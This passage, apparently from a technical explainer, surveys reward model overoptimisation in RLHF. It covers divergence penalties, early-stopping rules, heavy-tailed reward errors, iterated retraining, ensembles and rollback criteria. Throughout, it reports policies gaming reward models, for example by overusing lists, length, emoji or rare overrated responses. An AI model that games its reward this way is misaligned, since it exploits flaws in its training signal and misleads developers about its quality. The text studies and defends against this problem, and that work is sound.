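| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
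| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

The insulin results show why it matters to compare the states that policies visit, not only their actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses almost the same dose as the starting policy in any given state, but over time the small differences take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in problems with many steps, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are the same.

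The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. On insulin, a KL penalty on visits scored −48.9, almost as good as the −47.6 for χ², and on pandemic policy a KL penalty on state visits gave the best result of any penalty, −10.24. Most of the benefit outside the chatbot setting seems to come from measuring visits. The table shows each method at the penalty strength that gave the best task reward. A developer without access to the task reward would have to choose the strength some other way, although the χ² penalty on visits did well over a wider range of strengths. Training relies on a second network to estimate the divergence, so the theorem holds only as far as that estimate is accurate.

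### Stopping before the task reward can fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, limit the length of training instead. As in the earlier picture, each reward is a direction in the space of visit frequencies, and the possible policies form a solid with flat faces in that space. Training on the substitute first moves the policy straight in the substitute's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the task reward's direction, both returns rise. When the path reaches a face, it must turn to follow that face, and the new direction may lower the task return.

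Their rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. If training is about to move in a direction at angle φ to the substitute reward, the task reward could be up to θ further from that direction. Task return could therefore fall if φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. The developer can check this without knowing the task reward, because cos φ is the substitute return gained per unit of movement, divided by the most that any direction could gain. With θ = 20°, training should stop when the rate of gain drops below 34% of that maximum.

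Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grid worlds, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. The task return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and never fell with it, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. The rule stops training as soon as the return might fall under any task reward within θ, even if the return under the real one would have kept rising. Since about four in five runs had no fall to prevent, the rule makes sense mainly where a fall would be unacceptable.

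The experiments also used the exact angle θ. In practice, a developer has to estimate it from expert judgements or from the amount of training data. Overestimating θ only stops training sooner, but underestimating it removes the guarantee. The rule also requires the visit frequencies, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

### When no KL penalty is strong enough

In the example of the overrated response, raising β from 1 to 2 largely solved the problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that raising β can fail when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. In that case, for every β, some responses are overrated by more than β log(1/p), where p is the response's probability.

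Suppose a policy gives a total probability of 10/t to responses that the reward model overrates by more than t. Its average score rises by about 10 or more. The KL cost depends on how rare those responses were under the reference policy:

| Reference probability of an error above t | KL cost at t = 1,000 | KL cost at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 0.08 | 0.00015 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | about 10 | about 10 |

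With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same increase in score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy by choosing ever rarer and more overrated responses. It behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time, so its true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that the score can grow without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero and the true quality ends up no better than the reference policy's, so monitoring the KL divergence would not reveal the problem.

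Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the true quality of the optimum grow without limit if true quality has no upper limit and if errors and true quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other. They expect real reward models to violate the independence assumption. For example, a model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the same features as quality.

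Their measurements on two open reward models are mostly reassuring. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed, which implies light tails. For random strings of tokens, the evidence on Starling's tails was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found one at 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its probability was so small that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These tests measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors, and they don't cover newer reward models.

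Bounding the reward prevents this kind of failure. In the earlier example, capping every score at 1 would reduce the worthless response's probability at β = 1 from 69% to 0.03%. The cap has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the average score instead makes matters worse, because once the average is near the cap, the policy gains most by reducing its KL divergence, and with heavy-tailed errors it can do this while losing true quality. Capping each response also gives all good responses that would score above the cap the same reward, so the reward no longer favors the better ones.

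### How well held-out accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers most often judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, the share of pairs where it prefers the same response as the labeller. Each misranked pair counts as one error, whether the model overrates the worse response slightly or by 10 units of reward.

Wen, Lou and colleagues tested its predictive value in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). They used one reward model in place of human preferences and trained ten others on its choices, flipping a different percentage of the labels for each. They then optimised a Llama 3 chat model against each of the ten, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO, and measured the regret under the original reward model.

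More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but the relationship was weak, and models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret and severity of overoptimisation. Accuracy predicted regret better for best-of-n than for PPO, which Wen and colleagues attribute to best-of-n being more local and stable. The coverage bound is consistent with this explanation, since best-of-n has a fixed limit on its χ² divergence and PPO can diverge much further.

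Accuracy was less informative when the test prompts differed from those the policy would run on, and even paraphrasing the prompts made it less informative, especially for PPO. Collecting more responses per prompt helped, and for a fixed labelling budget this worked better than adding prompts. Collecting responses from several language models didn't consistently help. The flipped labels are a limitation of the study because human labellers also make systematic mistakes, which a policy can exploit more easily than random ones.

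A random test set can easily miss the errors that matter most. In the example of the overrated response, a developer who checks 1,000 responses from the reference policy has a 90% chance of missing the worthless one and measuring an error of zero. But scoring responses takes much less work than labelling them. If the developer samples and scores 50,000 responses and has a person check only the highest-scoring one, the chance of finding the error is 99%.

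## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

RLHF training moves the policy towards outputs that the old comparisons didn't cover, where the coverage bound is loose, so developers regularly replace the reward model. In *iterated RLHF*, they collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and train the policy again.

The new reward model shares data and a loss function with the old one, but no formula relates their scores. The scores should differ by more than a shift that depends only on the prompt, because retraining is meant to change how the model ranks responses. No theorem shows that the new optimum is better than the old one, so the case for retraining is empirical.

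The earlier example of an overrated, worthless response shows why retraining can work. Its reference probability is 0.0001, so a first batch of 1,000 comparisons, or 2,000 responses, has an 18% chance of including it. After training with β = 1, the policy gives that response 69% of the time. About 43% of new comparisons then pair it with a different response, and retraining on those labels quickly corrects its score.

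Retraining is worse at finding good responses that the reward model underrates. Suppose such a response has a reference probability of 0.001 and scores −3, while all others score 0. It appears about twice in the first batch of 2,000 responses. Training with β = 1 makes it about 20 times rarer, so it appears about once in every ten batches of that size.

### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

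Meta retrained its reward models repeatedly while developing the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports how accurately four successive models predicted human choices in four batches of comparisons from late 2024. Meta trained each model on all the batches up to that model's date.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
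|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Reward models were at least 71% accurate on batches they had trained on, but between 55% and 62% accurate on later ones, where guessing would get 50%. In a harder set of comparisons, which annotators made while chatting with the characters, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50.0% and 51.3%. Retraining restored accuracy on new batches and reduced it only slightly on old ones. The product and its users' conversations also changed between batches, along with the policy.

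Fresh prompts also increased engagement in a controlled test by Nie and colleagues, who trained the same starting policy on prompts from either the latest model's conversations or older models' conversations. Engagement depth, a measure of how much active users use the product, was 10.6% higher with the fresh prompts than with the older ones.

### Equally accurate reward models can train different policies

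Two reward models can both be highly accurate on the latest batch and still score the next policy's outputs differently. Eisenstein and colleagues showed this in 2023 with reward models that differed only in their random seeds. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models, changing only the seed that sets the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

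The reward models had almost the same accuracy. On a summarisation task, the largest averaged 71.4% on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose the same one only 39% to 45% of the time, across model sizes and both preference tasks. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed 55% to 70% of the time.

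These disagreements inflate the apparent gains from optimisation. With the largest summarisation models, picking the best of 64 responses raised the average score by 2.21 when measured by the reward model used to pick them, but by only 1.68, about a quarter less, when measured by reward models with other pretraining seeds. During RLHF, the reward models increasingly differed in how they ranked the policy's outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

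Eisenstein and colleagues call this problem *underspecification*, meaning that the preference data determine the reward model's scores on outputs similar to those in the data but not on others. Retraining adds labels for the policy's new outputs, but the next round of optimisation can lead the policy to produce outputs that those labels don't cover either.

### What ensembles fix

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so an error in one has less effect. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation task, best-of-64 with a single large reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3% when the models had different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90.0% when they had different pretraining seeds. Measured quality also fell less often during RLHF with ensembles.

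Ensembles of reward models didn't help with errors that all the members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot for helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Summaries doubled in length. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers. Each of these habits raised the scores of the whole ensemble.

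Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They simulated human labels with a larger reward model and flipped 25% of them to imitate human disagreement. Their ensembles used either the lowest score from five reward models or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. With PPO and a KL penalty of 0.01, both methods prevented overoptimisation without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

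Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and checked the outputs for specific patterns as well as for a drop in average score. A simulated labeller may rate lists or long answers highly, in which case a policy that overuses them appears to improve. This could explain part of the difference between the two results.

### Four rounds of retraining

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether repeated retraining removes overoptimisation. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model chose between them. A new reward model was trained on these choices, and PPO then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues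 ran every method with eight random seeds, except one with four.

The KL penalty was only 0.0001, a hundredth of the small penalty that Coste and colleagues combined with ensembles, so the policies could move very far from the starting model. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats (units based on natural logarithms). By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at such distances for every method that restarted the policy from the supervised model, the language model fine-tuned on example answers.

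Wolf and colleagues compared several options for each of three choices.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model; mean or minimum of all models so far; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with 70 million parameters; with 160 million, the mean and the minimum came close to pooling |
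| Starting policy | Supervised model; last trained policy; a point between the previous start and the trained policy | Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable |

Pooling also gives the reward model more data, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. But the version that used only the latest comparisons also improved greatly with a dataset that never grew, so fresh comparisons help on their own. Pooling may have a further advantage when the policy restarts from the supervised model, because the policy then passes through outputs like those of earlier rounds, which the older comparisons cover.

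Continuing from the last trained policy failed. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth because its outputs had become too uniform for further training to change much. Starting from an intermediate point improved the average score from round to round, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

Even with the best choices, the gains flattened after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. To track the overoptimisation, Wolf and colleagues put the reward model's and gold model's scores on the same scale and compared their distributions. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence. But this comparison can miss even complete disagreement. If the gold model scores two responses 1 and −1 and the reward model scores them −1 and 1, the two distributions are identical.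 The gold scores of the trained policies are therefore better evidence of overoptimisation than the distance between the distributions.

Retraining for more rounds doesn't necessarily lead to a stable result. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if retraining it on the outputs of the policy it produces yields the same model. A theorem from earlier work guarantees steady convergence to such a model, but only if a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's outputs. PPO doesn't generally meet this condition, for the reason given in Xu's work on tied actions. Even a stable reward model could be wrong about responses that its policy never gives.

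### What simulated labels can show about people

Simulated labels let researchers compare procedures against one known objective, with many seeds and at little cost. Wolf and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that, in their setting, pooling old and new data works better than discarding the old data, and that restarting training works better than continuing it. They are much weaker evidence that specific numbers, such as 200 nats or three rounds, would hold in a system with human labellers and larger models.

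The gold model applies the same standard in every round, whereas human annotators disagree with each other and can change their minds. Coste and colleagues put their usual agreement at 60% to 75%. The gold model is also a trained network and makes errors. When the policy is 200 nats from its starting point, the gold model is scoring text unlike anything it was trained on, and nobody checked those scores against human judgement.

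Two sets of verdicts can agree on average but differ on individual responses. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), the combined verdicts of three language models favoured the larger of two Llama models on 66% of 100 prompts, and human annotators favoured it on 63%. But the two sets of verdicts matched on only 74% of the prompts, when about 54% would match by chance. A policy optimised against the language models' verdicts could exploit the cases where people disagree with them.

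Using a judge from the same model family as the reward models can also bias the evaluation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses Qwen3 models for both, and warns that part of the measured advantage could reflect agreement with the judge rather than human preference. It adds that even agreement between two such judges wouldn't establish that people would consider the outputs good.

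The direct check is to ask people about the trained policy's outputs. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a Llama model trained on simulated customer feedback wrote product descriptions. Human participants preferred them to the baseline model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain carried over to people to some extent. However, participants chose the description that would make them more likely to buy, so their preferences don't show that the descriptions were accurate.

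### Changing the reward model's base

A developer who retrains a reward model may be tempted to also start from a newer or stronger language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such a change by training one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. The paper's benchmark, also called RewardBench 2, measures how often a reward model picks the one correct response out of four. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine language-model benchmarks.

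The table shows reward models that shared the same training settings. Where it gives two values, Malik and colleagues trained two such models. The last two columns average different sets of benchmarks, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Policy with best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
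| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9, 71.9 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0, 59.1 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama Instruct were more accurate and better at choosing among 16 finished responses, but PPO barely improved the policy when it used them. Repeating the PPO runs with a weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. Nine reward models from the policy's own lineage, trained on matching prompts, had RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

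Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a base model from the policy's lineage. The evidence comes from one policy and only three Llama Instruct reward models, and it doesn't establish why the mismatch hurts. Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama model, so the difference must come from later training. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to the outputs of their own base model, which may be part of the explanation.

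Changing the base model can also change the reward model's value biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, even with the same source and amount of preference data. A developer who replaces the base model and the data together can't tell which caused a change in the policy.

### Updating during training

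Some systems update the reward model throughout training instead of in separate rounds. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updates both the reward model and the policy as new preference labels arrive. With Gemma models, fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same performance as ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The method also uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to have labeled, so the improvement can't be attributed to frequent updating alone. Labeling uncertain responses could also help correct scores that are too low, because a policy that follows the current scores rarely produces the responses they underrate.

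*CoRe* (2026) applies the idea to video. When a generator was trained against a fixed reward model, the reward rose while image quality declined, so CoRe keeps refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and the reward model together on reasoning problems and also checks answers with rules. It reports better results from combining the learned and rule-based rewards than from using either alone.

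However, the policy and the reward model can adapt to each other without getting closer to what people want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that they may settle on a new, less visible form of reward hacking, and concludes that human preference data from outside the loop remain necessary.

Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged and penalise exploits as they appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model reads the policy's outputs during training and writes descriptions of suspicious patterns. A judge then checks later outputs for these patterns, and the policy loses reward for each match. This can address exploits sooner than a new round of labelling, but it covers only the patterns the language model detects.

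### A procedure for one round

The following steps combine these findings. They are a reasonable default, but no experiment has compared the whole procedure with its alternatives.

1. Set aside a judge and a set of prompts that play no part in training. The best judge is a group of people. If a language model has to do most of the judging, choose one that never trained on the preference data and comes from a different family than the reward model. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model trained on the same preferences missed some of the reward hacking that a separately trained language model revealed.
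2. Collect comparisons on the current policy's outputs, using recent prompts and the same guidelines as before. Include some outputs from the supervised model, because the policy will start there again.
3. Train a new reward model on all the comparisons so far, starting from the same base model as last time. Pooling assumes that the old labels still answer the same question. Nie and colleagues credit their consistent guidelines for the compatibility of their batches. If the guidelines have changed, relabel a sample of the old comparisons before including them.
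4. Measure accuracy on each batch separately. It should rise on the newest batch and hold steady on the others. The within-prompt variance test can then find the prompts on which the old and new reward models disagree most, and a person should read those responses.
5. Restart the policy from the supervised model, keep the KL penalty, and save several checkpoints along the way.
6. Have the outside judge compare the checkpoints with the best policy from earlier rounds. Release a new one only if it wins.

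Test labels need more care than training labels. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models on comparisons labelled by one randomly chosen annotator, training seemed to make almost no difference, with accuracy at 59.0% before and between 58.9% and 60.2% after. On comparisons where three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Models trained on the noisier single labels did just as well on this test, so a developer can reserve repeated labelling for the test set. Cases on which people disagree still matter, but they need to be examined separately.

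*MORPH* (2026), a system for search, not chat, uses a strict version of the last step. It accepts a round only if the best checkpoint beats the best earlier score on a separate validation set. Otherwise it stops training and keeps the earlier model. A small win can still be luck. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If ten checkpoints were exactly as good as the old policy and their results were independent, the highest-scoring one would still win about 52.4% of its comparisons on average. The developer should therefore choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and confirm the win on another.

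### When to roll back

The clearest warning is a reward-model score that keeps rising while the outside judge's assessment stalls or gets worse. Nie and colleagues saw this pattern in version 12 of their chatbot. In 70.7% of comparisons, a reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12's responses higher than those of the previous version. The normal range for successful versions was 50% to 65%. A reward model trained on internal conversations scored version 12's responses higher in only 43.7% of comparisons. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth, a measure of how regularly people use the product, hardly changed.

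The developers now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a sign of overfitting, and they aim for about 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. The limit is based on a single failure, so other developers should derive their own from past rounds. A win rate within the limit doesn't prove that a policy is good, because both reward models may share an error.

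Simple counts can reveal some shared errors. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and Nie and colleagues brought it down by changing the annotation guidelines and the training data. Developers can also track how long responses are and how often they contain lists, stock phrases and refusals, then compare these figures with those for the preferred responses in the preference data. For example, the jump in list-format answers from Eisenstein and colleagues' chatbot would have justified stopping a release.

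Rolling back means restoring the last accepted policy for users and starting the next training run from the supervised model, not from the failed policy. The failed policy's outputs are still worth labelling because they include the responses the reward model overrates most. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, comparisons of outputs from the badly overoptimised first-round policies made the second reward model more reliable.
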